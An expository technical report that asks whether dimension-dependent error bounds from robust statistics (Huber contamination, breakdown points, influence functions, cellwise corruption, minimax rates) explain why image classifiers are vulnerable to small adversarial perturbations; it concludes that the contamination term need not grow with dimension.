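# Do robust-statistics lower bounds explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

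## The proposed explanation and the two fields behind it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Most current ones are neural networks trained on pictures that people have already labelled. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel one that someone has altered by an amount too small to matter to a human viewer. Researchers call a picture altered in this way, within a stated limit, an adversarial example.

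Robust statistics is an older field and is not specific to images. It studies how well anyone can estimate a quantity, such as an average, when part of the data is wrong. Some of its error bounds grow with the number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate measurements in each data point, and images have thousands of these. This report examines whether those bounds therefore explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

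A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. This count is the image's input dimension. Each number lies on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), which image files usually divide into 255 steps. If an attacker moves each number up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range, a picture of a cat still shows the same cat, perhaps a little grainier. Within that limit, the attacker can nearly always find a combination of changes that makes a classifier with ordinary training change its label.

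### Measuring a small change

The limit of 8/255 is the attacker's perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A budget is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Two norms matter most for images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so the budget of 8/255 per value is an ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate.

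The same alteration can look tiny in one norm and substantial in the other. Suppose the attacker changes all d coordinates by the same amount δ, some up and some down. The ℓ2 length is then

√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = √(dδ²) = δ√d.

For the small colour image, δ is 8/255, or about 0.0314, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the maximum length, δ√d, is about 1.74. Switching just three of the image's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1 would produce a change of almost the same length, √3 or about 1.73. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, the same limit of 8/255 allows a length of up to about 12.2. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel value therefore allows larger ℓ2 changes as images get bigger. An attacker who changes fewer values, or changes them by less, stays below these maximums.

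Researchers score a classifier under attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define the complementary quantity, robust error, as the probability that a random labelled example has at least one permitted change that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is right about 95 of 100 pictures, and an attacker could make it misclassify 40 of those 95, its robust accuracy is 55%. Because the definition uses the worst change, an attack that fails on a picture does not show that the picture is safe, since some other permitted change might have worked.

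The word "wrongly" is also slightly ambiguous. A theorem may require that the classifier's answer changes, that it differs from the true label of the altered picture, or that it differs from the true label of the original. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that the three versions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. They differ for a perfect classifier, whose answer by definition always matches the true label of the altered picture.

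### The discovery

Hanneke and Shaeiri trace research on the robustness of models at the time of use back more than two decades. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the topic wide attention and gave adversarial examples their name. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly in general, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a visually similar image close to the original that the network misclassified.

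They reported distortion as ℓ2 length divided by √d, which gives a typical change per pixel value. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps. Handwritten digits needed a larger change, about 0.06 per pixel for networks with two hidden layers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times the adversarial distortion, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label. So the size of a change explains little by itself, and the attacker's advantage comes from choosing its direction.

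Two further findings from the same experiments were evidence against the idea that adversarial examples were a quirk of one badly trained network. Changes that Szegedy and colleagues had computed for one model also fooled others, in 2% to 87% of cases depending on the pair of models. Simple linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the pixel values for each label, were also vulnerable at about the same distortion as the networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this point to argue against blaming deep networks in particular.

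Later work adds a reason to suspect that dimension plays a role. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to a range of smaller sizes, varying the number of pixels but not the subject matter, and attacked several kinds of network at each size. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. The researchers say the experiment does not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of image data, or the design of the networks.

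### Robust statistics and its lower bounds

Statisticians distinguish a population, the probability distribution that the data come from, from a sample, the finite set of observations available. With clean data, the gap between the two closes as the sample grows. In one dimension, the average of n observations typically misses the population average by about 1/√n standard deviations. Corrupted data introduce an error that remains no matter how large the sample is.

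The standard model of corruption comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992, dealt with estimating the centre of a normal distribution when some of the data come from elsewhere. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. In Huber contamination, the data come from the mixture

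(1−ε)P + εQ,

where P is the true distribution and Q is anything at all. If ε is 0.05, about one observation in twenty comes from Q, and the statistician knows neither which ones they are nor what Q looks like. The sample average copes badly. If P has average 0 and Q puts all its weight at a distant point M, the average of the mixture is εM, which is as large as M makes it. The median hardly notices, because it depends on the order of the observations and not on how far out the extreme ones lie. Huber looked for the best estimators between these two. (Later theory added other yardsticks, such as the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can ruin an estimate completely, and the influence function, which gives the effect of a vanishingly small amount of it.)

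Total variation distance measures how far contamination can take the data from the truth. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Mixing in a fraction ε of another distribution changes the probability of any event by at most ε, so the contaminated distribution is always within total variation distance ε of P. The distance does not depend on how far observations move, so misplacing 5% of the data counts as at most 0.05 whether the points land nearby or a million units away. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) also describes a stronger opponent, who inspects the sample and then replaces a fraction of the points, whereas Huber's opponent can only add points.

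A minimax lower bound measures how much damage is inevitable. It is an error that no method can beat on every distribution in a stated class. Balakrishnan and Tong (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, define minimax risk, the quantity being bounded, as the smallest worst-case risk among all estimators. A proof in the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) shows how such a bound can arise even in one dimension.

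Let P be the normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. A contaminator who controls a fraction ε of the data can add probability on the right so that the resulting curve is symmetric around some point b above 0, or add it on the left to produce the mirror image, symmetric around −b. The two curves have the same shape and sit 2b apart. If an estimator shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to the estimate, its estimates for the two curves must differ by 2b. The correct answer is 0 both times, since P is the same, so the estimator is off by at least b on one of them. With 10% contamination, b is about 0.14 standard deviations. The median's error never exceeds b in the limit of unlimited data, so the bound is exact.

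More observations would not help, because the argument compares entire populations. A minimax lower bound means that for each method, there is some distribution in the class on which the method does badly. That distribution may not be the one at hand, so we can't draw conclusions about photographs from the bound without showing that they resemble the hard members of the class.

### The chain of inference

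With both fields in view, the proposed explanation has four links:

1. The error of robust estimation must grow with dimension.
2. A classifier is an estimate made from data.
3. Altering a test image is a kind of contamination.
4. So, in high dimension, small changes to each pixel must win.

This is a reconstruction of an inference that comes naturally to people who know both literatures. It would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one author, though parts of it appear in print. *Robustness in train and test time*, a set of lecture notes by Vepakomma, covers corrupted training data and altered test inputs, both as robustness. The notes also include an example that seems to fit the first link well, in which the centre of a cloud of points in d dimensions is estimated by taking the median of each coordinate separately. An opponent who controls a fraction ε of the points can shift every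 one of these medians by roughly ε, so the total error is proportional to ε√d.

*The Cost of Compression* (2025) makes a related comparison between linear sketches and image classifiers. It is mainly about linear sketches, which are short summaries of long lists of numbers from which a program can estimate a list's ℓ2 length. Its attack on these sketches adds up many small random changes that all push the output in the same direction. The paper then raises the possibility that image classifiers, which contain large linear parts, may fail at least partly for the same reason. This possible explanation does not involve contaminated training data.

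The ε√d in robust statistics and the δ√d in adversarial examples are different quantities, though their resemblance gives the chain much of its appeal. The square root has the same origin in both, since a vector with d equal entries is √d times as long as any single entry. But ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted, and it doesn't limit how far the bad points may lie from the good ones. δ is a distance in pixel values, and the attacker may move every test image by up to that much. Each link in the chain needs its own test, including the claim that error *must* grow. Finding one estimator that does badly is weak evidence for that claim.

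### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

The conclusion that small changes "must" win is itself unclear, because people who call adversarial examples unavoidable can mean claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim covers every possible classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of how images and labels are distributed, so lack of data cannot explain the vulnerability it describes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derived a minimax bound that separates this kind of difficulty from the ordinary difficulty of learning. They measure how far the error under attack exceeds the lowest error possible without an attack. For a class of smooth distributions, this excess splits into two terms. One shrinks as the sample grows, though slowly in high dimension, and the other depends on the attack radius and remains even when the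 distribution is known.

Suppose the more likely label switches from A to B somewhere along a straight line through the space of inputs. A classifier that ignores the switch is wrong on one side of it, while one that follows the switch has a boundary there, and an attacker can push nearby inputs across it. Either choice adds error, which in smoother cases is roughly proportional to the attack radius. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data fill the whole cube of possible inputs, so the two classes can touch, but photographs of cats and lorries may well leave empty space between the classes.

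A weaker claim is that robust classifiers exist but cannot be learned with a realistic amount of data or computation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly separates failures of robustness caused by geometry, too few samples, and excessive computational demands. Zhao cites learning problems where a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, yet no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find it. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that requiring robustness raises the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. However, their result only guarantees a classifier nearly as robust as the best one in a chosen family, which is of little use if every classifier in that family is fragile.

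The weakest claim concerns classifiers as people train them now. The 2013 experiments support a claim of this kind, as does any later test of a particular network. A theorem may also make a claim of intermediate strength. Judging by its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers most networks of one design, but allows for exceptions.

The four-link chain switches between these claims. A lower bound on estimation limits what a method can extract from corrupted data, so it belongs with the claims about learning. The conclusion seems to apply to every possible classifier, and the evidence that makes it sound plausible comes from networks that engineers have trained. A single robust classifier, however it was produced, would refute the claim about all possible classifiers but leave open the claims about learning and present practice. A practical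 training method that reliably produced such classifiers would refute all of them.

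## What breakdown points and influence functions measure

Whether robust estimation gets worse in high dimensions depends on how one measures an estimator's weakness. The two standard measures are the breakdown point and the influence function. Frank Hampel developed both in the late 1960s, after John Tukey showed in 1960 how little contamination it takes to make a standard method perform poorly.

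Tukey took data from a standard normal distribution and mixed in a small fraction ε from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. The added observations are hard to spot because about two-thirds of them fall within three standard deviations of the centre, as nearly all the ordinary ones do. Tukey then compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. On normal data the mean deviation is 88% as efficient, so it needs 100 observations to match the standard deviation's precision with 88. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) reports that the contamination at which the two measures are equally efficient is 0.18%, or fewer than two observations in a thousand, a figure that includes a correction by Huber. The result surprised most statisticians at the time, according to *On the Efficiency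 of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014).

This contamination affects the average less than the standard deviation. In large samples, it multiplies the average's variance by 1 + 8ε. The median has a higher variance than the average until ε reaches about 10%, where both have about 1.8 times the variance of the average on clean data. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging, does better than either. According to Hampel, trimming 6% at each end keeps efficiency above about 95% at every level of contamination from 0 to 10%. Such levels are realistic, since Hampel judged that data sets usually contain 5–10% wrong values.

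In Huber contamination, including Tukey's example, only the share of odd observations is small, whereas an attacker's perturbation budget limits the size of each change.

### Breakdown points

David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the breakdown point its usual finite-sample form in 1983. As Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) explain in *Cellwise Outliers*, it is the smallest fraction of observations that someone must replace to carry the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For an estimator T and a sample X of n observations,

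ε* = min { m/n : sup |T(Xᵐ) − T(X)| = ∞ },

where Xᵐ is any data set obtained from X by replacing at most m observations, and "sup" means the largest value over all such replacements.

Data that Cushny and Peebles published in 1905 on how much two drugs prolonged sleep show how the definition works. The smallest of the ten differences between the drugs is 0.0 and the largest is 4.6. Between them, in increasing order, come 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, then 1.3 twice, and then 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4. Suppose a typist enters the largest value as 46.

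| Estimator | Original data | With 46 in place of 4.6 | Replacements needed for breakdown | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2 of 10 | 10% |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The larger the typing error, the further it moves the mean. The trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest values, so one wild value can't move it arbitrarily far, but two on the same side can. The median of ten numbers is the average of the fifth and sixth in sorted order, so it takes five wild values on the same side to move it arbitrarily far.

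No estimator that shifts with the data can have a breakdown point above about one half. Suppose someone replaces half of the observations with copies of the other half, moved a million units to the right. The two halves then differ only in position, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is genuine.

A breakdown point does not measure how large the error gets at lower levels of contamination. For a normal distribution, the median's worst-case error rises from 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination to 0.97 at 40% and about 2.1 at 49%. All these errors are finite, so the breakdown point does not distinguish between them. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, warned that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as using a method with one below 5%.

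### Breakdown in many dimensions

In one dimension the median is the point with half the data on either side. Points in a plane or a higher-dimensional space have no natural order, so in 1975 Tukey proposed defining the median as the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points that lie on one side of any line through it (a plane in three dimensions, a hyperplane in more), counting those on the line itself. A point at the edge of the cloud has a depth near zero, because some line through it has almost all the data on the other side.

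*Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) proves that the breakdown point of Tukey's median is at least 1/(d+1) in d dimensions and can be as high as 1/3 when the data are symmetric. *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) confirms the value of 1/3 for a broad class of symmetric distributions in two or more dimensions.

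A short argument shows where the third comes from. Put a fraction ε of the data at one distant point. Every line through that point touches the whole pile, so the pile's depth is at least ε. Through any other location, one can draw a line that has the pile on one side and no more than half of the good data on the other, which limits the depth there to (1−ε)/2. The pile therefore becomes the deepest point once ε exceeds (1−ε)/2, which happens at ε = 1/3. The number of dimensions plays no part in this calculation. (The median's accuracy also holds up: Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that no method improves on its error by more than a constant factor.)

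Other well-known estimators do have breakdown points that fall as the dimension d grows. *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter* (Maronna, 1976) introduced a family of estimators for the centre of the data and its scatter matrix, a d×d table that records how far the data spread in each direction. None of these estimators has a breakdown point above 1/(d+1). For images with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 3 bad images in 10,000. Donoho and Gasko found the same upper limit for several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest.

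Tyler (2014), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, a technical report written in 1986, explained why the breakdown point of Maronna's estimators is at most 1/(d+1) in d dimensions. These estimators give less weight to observations far from the centre, which caps each observation's contribution to the scatter matrix at some value K. The equation that defines the matrix also fixes the average contribution at exactly d, or 1 for each of d perpendicular directions, so K must be larger than d. Suppose that a fraction ε of the data sits at one very distant point. Those observations each contribute close to K, all in the same direction, for a total of about εK. If εK is more than 1, no matrix with a finite spread in that direction can satisfy the equation. Breakdown therefore occurs once ε passes 1/K, which is less than 1/d. Bad observations piled up at the centre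 cause a different failure, once their fraction reaches 1 − d/K. Setting K = d + 1 makes these two thresholds equal and gives the highest possible breakdown point, 1/(d+1).

The contaminator does more damage by lining up all the bad data in one direction, because the estimator's tolerance for bad data is split among d directions. Tyler showed that some estimators in the same family have breakdown points close to 1/2 when the contamination doesn't line up this way.

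The ceiling applies to these estimators, not to the problem of finding a centre in general. *Robust and efficient estimation of high dimensional scatter and location* (2015) traces the difficulty to the scatter matrix, since the same kind of estimator can find the centre with a breakdown point of 1/2 when the scatter is known. Hubert and colleagues report that even when the scatter is unknown, some estimators of both centre and scatter can withstand the replacement of almost half the observations. The median of each coordinate taken separately also has a breakdown point of 1/2 in every dimension. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, Peng and Neykov (2026) worked out the smallest achievable worst-case error for normal data, which is finite at every level of contamination below one half. The breakdown point of a robust estimator therefore need not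 fall as the dimension grows.

### Influence functions and input gradients

Hampel's influence function measures what happens long before breakdown. Let T(F) be the value that an estimator gives when the data follow the distribution F, and let Δₓ be the distribution with all its probability at the point x. The influence function is

IF(x; T, F) = lim (t→0) [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

The influence function at x is the change in the estimate when a tiny share t of the probability moves to x, divided by t. *Short course on robust statistics* derives the two standard examples. For the average, the influence function is x minus the population average, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median m of a distribution with density f, it is +1/(2f(m)) when x is above m and −1/(2f(m)) when x is below. These values are ±1.25 for a standard normal distribution, so an extra observation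 at 1,000 has the same effect on the median as one at 2.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. It is infinite for the average and 1.25 for the median. Multiplying it by ε gives the approximate worst error from a small contamination. For the median at 10% contamination, this approximation is 0.125 standard deviations, while the true worst case is 0.14.

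Hampel also defined the local-shift sensitivity, which is the steepest slope of the influence function. It describes the effect of moving one existing observation slightly, as rounding does. On this measure the average does better than the median, which reverses the earlier ranking. The average's influence function has a slope of 1 everywhere, so moving one of n observations by a small amount h moves the average by h/n. For the median, an observation that moves just past the centre has as much effect as one that moves far past it. The median's influence function therefore jumps from −1.25 to +1.25 at the centre, and its local-shift sensitivity is infinite.

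The effect of dimension again depends on the method. Chen and Tyler showed that the gross-error sensitivity of Tukey's median does not change with dimension when the distribution is the same in all directions. For normal data it is 1.25, the same as for the ordinary median. For M-estimates and a related family called S-estimates, the sensitivity tends to grow in proportion to √d.

Influence functions describe only infinitesimal contamination. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* that estimators with identical influence functions can cope very differently with larger amounts. Statisticians therefore also use the breakdown point.

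Influence functions and the gradients used in many attacks on classifiers are both derivatives, but of different quantities. A classifier typically computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The input gradient of a score is a list of d numbers, one per coordinate of the image, each giving the rate at which the score changes as that coordinate changes.

| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | What responds |
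|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | A fraction of the observations, by any amount | The other observations and the method | The estimate |
| Influence function | The share of data at one point, from zero to slightly more | The method and the proportions of the remaining data | The estimate |
| Local-shift sensitivity | The position of one observation, slightly | The other observations and the method | The estimate |
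| Input gradient | The coordinates of one test image, slightly | The training data and the trained classifier | The score for that image |

For a classifier, the estimate is the set of network parameters that training produces. A small gross-error sensitivity would mean that a few bad training images hardly change those parameters. It would not limit how steeply the trained classifier's scores change between nearby images. In a linear classifier, for example, the input gradient is the list of weights, whether a robust or a fragile method produced them.

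### One image as a sample of pixels

Treating a single image as the data set can bring the two subjects closer. Its 3,072 numbers become the observations, and the classifier becomes an estimator that combines them into a decision. Suppose each number yields evidence, positive if it favours "cat" and negative if it favours "lorry", and the classifier takes the median. An attacker can then arbitrarily change the evidence from up to 1,535 of the numbers without moving the median outside the range of the evidence from the rest.

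Now let the attacker lower every piece of evidence by the same small amount δ. The order of the values doesn't change, so the middle of the list moves down by exactly δ:

median(e₁ − δ, …, e_d − δ) = median(e₁, …, e_d) − δ.

If the median was less than δ above zero, the verdict changes. The mean, the trimmed mean and every other estimator that shifts with the data also move by exactly δ. Statisticians normally want this property. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high all day, a good estimate of the day's typical reading should also be two degrees too high. A high breakdown point therefore gives no protection against a small change to every data point.

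Capping the evidence from each value also protects against large changes to a few values, but not against small changes to all of them. Huber's estimator for the centre of a normal distribution replaces each deviation t by the nearest value between −k and k, which limits the effect of any single observation. Suppose the same cap is applied to an image's 3,072 pixel values, with k = 1, and each value contributes evidence of 0.1 in favour of "cat", for a total of 307.2. Without the cap, an attacker could make the total negative by altering one value, if that value's evidence could be made negative enough. With the cap, the attacker can lower each contribution only from 0.1 to −1, a loss of 1.1, and so has to alter at least 280 values. But an attacker who can alter all the values need only reduce the evidence from each by slightly more than 0.1, which leaves every contribution within the cap.

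This example shows that resistance to a few large changes and resistance to many small ones are different properties, even in an estimator simple enough to analyse by hand. It does not predict how any particular network will behave, because real networks combine neighbouring pixels through many layers rather than taking medians of separate pieces of pixel evidence.

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, made the difference precise. Their attacker sees the whole sample and may change every observation, provided that

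((|Δx₁|ᵖ + … + |Δx_N|ᵖ)/N)^(1/p) ≤ η,

where Δxᵢ is the change to observation i. With p = 2, for example, the left side is the ℓ2 length of the whole change divided by √N. The adversarial influence function is the largest change in the estimate that the attacker can cause, divided by η, as η shrinks to zero. They cite adversarial examples as one motivation, though their analysis concerns estimates of a single number.

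Any estimator that shifts with the data has an adversarial influence of at least 1, because the attacker can add η to every observation. For p of 1 or more, the average attains this minimum, although a single extreme observation can move it arbitrarily far. The median can do much worse against the attacker. With 1,001 observations and p = 2, an attacker who changes only the middle observation can move the median by η√1,001, or about 32η, if η is small enough. Lai and Bayraktar found that the estimator with the least adversarial influence performs poorly against outliers, and they derived compromises that limit both kinds of damage.

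### Corruption cell by cell

Classical robust statistics does have one setting in which a tiny amount of corruption per coordinate overwhelms the data as a whole. Arrange a data set as a table, with one row for each image and one column for each of the 3,072 positions in it. Huber contamination spoils whole rows. In 2009 Alqallaf and colleagues introduced a model of cellwise contamination, in which each cell of the table goes bad independently with probability ε. A row escapes only if all d of its cells do, so the share of rows with at least one bad cell is

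1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

Hubert and colleagues give the example of 5% bad cells, which affect 51% of rows when each row has d = 14 cells and 97% when d = 70. When d = 3,072, about 95% of rows contain a bad cell if 0.1% of cells are bad, and half of them do if only about 0.023% are. A method that needs most rows to be entirely clean then has no guarantee, even though more than 99.9% of the cells are correct.

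Cellwise contamination also produces a ceiling that falls with dimension, and this one covers a wider class of estimators. It applies to any estimator of the centre that rotates with the data, meaning that rotating all the points rotates the estimate in the same way. Hubert and colleagues show that the cellwise breakdown point of such an estimator, the fraction of bad cells per column that can ruin it, is at most about 1/d. Changing one cell in each row can make every row add up to the same enormous total. All the points then lie on one distant flat surface, and so must the estimate. If the changes are spread evenly over the columns, they affect only about 1/d of the cells in each column. For 10,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, four bad cells per column are enough.

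Giving up the rotation property avoids this problem. The median of each column taken separately does not rotate with the data, and it keeps a breakdown point of 1/2. No such shortcut exists for the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together, but newer methods can still estimate it despite bad cells. One of them, cellMCD, alternates between flagging cells that fit badly with the rest and re-estimating the centre and covariance from the others. Its objective adds a penalty for each flagged cell, and by default it must leave at least three-quarters of the cells in each column unflagged.

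Recent work extends the approach to larger problems. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) uses an estimator that handles bad cells and bad rows together and is unaffected by sufficiently extreme outliers. *Fast and Scalable Cellwise-Robust Ensembles for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) deals with prediction when there are many more variables than observations. In *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2020) studied how accurately the mean can be estimated when an adversary corrupts individual coordinates. They proved that exploiting structure in the data can make the estimate more accurate. In their experiments, repairing the bad cells and then applying a robust estimator worked better than ignoring that structure, even when the corruption was large.

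Structure helps because good cells carry information about bad ones. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 297 cars. One car is recorded as reaching 60 miles per hour in 0 seconds, which is obviously wrong even without checking the other columns. The width of a small Fiat looks unremarkable among all the cars and stands out only given its top speed and acceleration. An algorithm that predicts each cell from the other columns flags the Fiat's width as well.

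All of this still concerns rare gross errors. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, an image of 3,072 numbers contains about three bad ones, each of which could be wrong by any amount, and the rest are exactly right. An adversarial example within a budget of 8/255 may change every number, which is a contamination rate of 100%, while the cellwise guarantees require most cells in every column to be clean. These methods also cannot rely on finding the altered cells. They flag a cell when it differs too much from what the other cells predict, and a change of 3% of the brightness range can easily be smaller than the ordinary error of that prediction.

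## How the error of robust estimation depends on dimension

The proposed explanation starts from the claim that the error of robust estimation must grow with dimension. The simplest test is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution in d dimensions, written N(μ, I), where μ is the mean and the identity matrix I means that the coordinates are independent, each with variance 1. The error is the ℓ2 distance between the estimate and μ. A breakdown point shows only whether that distance stays finite, whereas link 1 is about how large it gets.

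### The two-point lower bound

The one-dimensional bound from the lecture notes covered only estimators that shift with the data. A two-point argument covers every estimator, in any number of dimensions. Take two normal distributions whose means μ₁ and μ₂ are a distance Δ apart, and suppose a contaminator can turn both into the same distribution R:

(1−ε)N(μ₁, I) + εQ₁ = R = (1−ε)N(μ₂, I) + εQ₂.

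The statistician sees only observations from R and so cannot tell which of the two means is the true one. Any estimate is at least Δ/2 from one of them, however large the sample.

The remaining step is to find out how large Δ can be. Huber's contaminator can add probability but not take any away, so the density of R must everywhere be at least 1−ε times the higher of the two normal densities. The higher density has a total probability of 1 + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two normals. Since R has a total probability of 1, this gives

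(1−ε)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, or TV ≤ ε/(1−ε).

*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses this condition to derive lower bounds for many estimation problems. For two normals, TV equals 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal observation falls below x. At ε = 0.1, TV can be at most 0.111, so Φ(Δ/2) can be at most 0.556 and Δ at most about 0.28. An error of half of Δ, or about 0.14, is therefore unavoidable.

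The number of dimensions does not affect this figure. The two normal distributions differ only along the line through their means, so extra dimensions do not help distinguish them.

The same calculation also gives an upper bound, which is needed because a lower bound that does not grow with d does not prove that the best achievable error doesn't grow either. With unlimited data, the statistician knows R exactly and could in principle list every mean that could have produced R after contamination. Any two means on the list satisfy the condition above, so they are at most 0.28 apart. The true mean is on the list, so picking any entry gives an error of at most 0.28. At 10% contamination and with unlimited data, the best possible worst-case error is therefore between 0.14 and 0.28, whether d is 1 or 3,072.

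### Where the √d comes from

By contrast, the ℓ2 error of the median taken separately in each coordinate can grow as √d. Suppose the contaminator places 10% of the data far out in the positive direction of every coordinate at once. Each median then moves up by 0.14, its worst-case error in one dimension. The ℓ2 error is therefore 0.14√d however much data there is, or about 7.7 for d = 3,072 and 14 for d = 10,000.

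This estimator wastes information because it handles each coordinate separately. The same tenth of the observations is extreme in all 10,000 coordinates, which would be easy to notice if the coordinates were examined together. The size of the error also depends on the norm, and the ℓ∞ error is still only 0.14.

Other natural methods have the same weakness. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that its error can also reach the order of ε√d if all the outliers lie in the same direction. Discarding distant observations and averaging the rest does no better. A clean observation in 10,000 dimensions typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because its squared deviations average 1 per coordinate and add up to about 10,000. Discarding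 points at that distance would therefore remove most of the clean data. A contaminator can put 10% of the data at a point that is 1 above the mean in every coordinate. That point is also 100 from the mean, and none of its coordinates looks unusual, but the contamination moves the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

How far a bad observation can lie from the good ones without standing out depends on the kind of data. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, studied lists of proportions that add up to 1, such as the vote shares that constituencies report to a central office. Two such lists are never more than √2 apart in ℓ2 distance, however many candidates there are. The ordinary average therefore has an ℓ2 error of order 1/√n + ε, which no estimator can improve by more than a constant factor. By contrast, two images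 with d pixel values between 0 and 1 can be as much as √d apart.

### The optimal rate

Tukey's median avoids the factor √d by considering every direction in space and not only the coordinate axes. Along any one direction the problem is one-dimensional, and contamination can shift the median by only a small multiple of ε. The ℓ2 distance between two points equals the largest gap between them along any direction, so a point that is nearly right in every direction is close to μ. For a sample of n observations, Chen and colleagues put its error at the order of

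√(d/n) + ε,

which is also the minimax rate, up to a constant factor.

Dimension appears only in the sampling term √(d/n), which does not depend on contamination. The average of n clean observations misses the mean by about 1/√n in each coordinate, and across d coordinates these errors combine to an ℓ2 error of about √(d/n). For d = 3,072, this term falls from about 0.55 with 10,000 observations to 0.055 with a million, while the contamination term ε stays at 0.1 if 10% of the data is contaminated. The two terms are equal at about 307,000 observations.

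A higher dimension can even increase the number of outliers that do no noticeable harm, because it increases the sampling error, and outliers are noticeable only when their effect exceeds that error. Tukey's median keeps the error rate it has on clean data with up to about √(nd) outliers, while the coordinatewise median keeps its rate only up to about √n. For a million observations with 3,072 coordinates, these limits are roughly 55,000 and 1,000 outliers, ignoring constants.

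Bateni and Dalalyan rank five models of contamination, from Huber's to one in which an adversary inspects the sample before corrupting it. Peng and Neykov's results imply that, when estimating the mean of a normal distribution, this stronger adversary worsens the optimal rate by at most a constant factor as long as ε stays clearly below one half. The contamination term therefore remains independent of dimension even under the stronger adversary.

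### Filtering

Tukey's median is impractical for images because computing it exactly is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm probably does not exist. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another accurate method, which combines one-dimensional estimates along a set of directions. The number of directions is exponential in d, and for d = 3,072, even 2ᵈ has 925 digits.

Until 2016, all known estimators that ran in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the size of the data) had errors of order ε√d, according to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*. For anyone who needed a usable method, link 1 was true in practice. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, then gave the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not depend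 on dimension. For the normal mean, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε). Lai, Rao and Vempala independently reached ε√log d in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). At ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, these expressions come to about 0.15 and 0.30, compared with 10 for ε√d. (All three leave out constant factors.)

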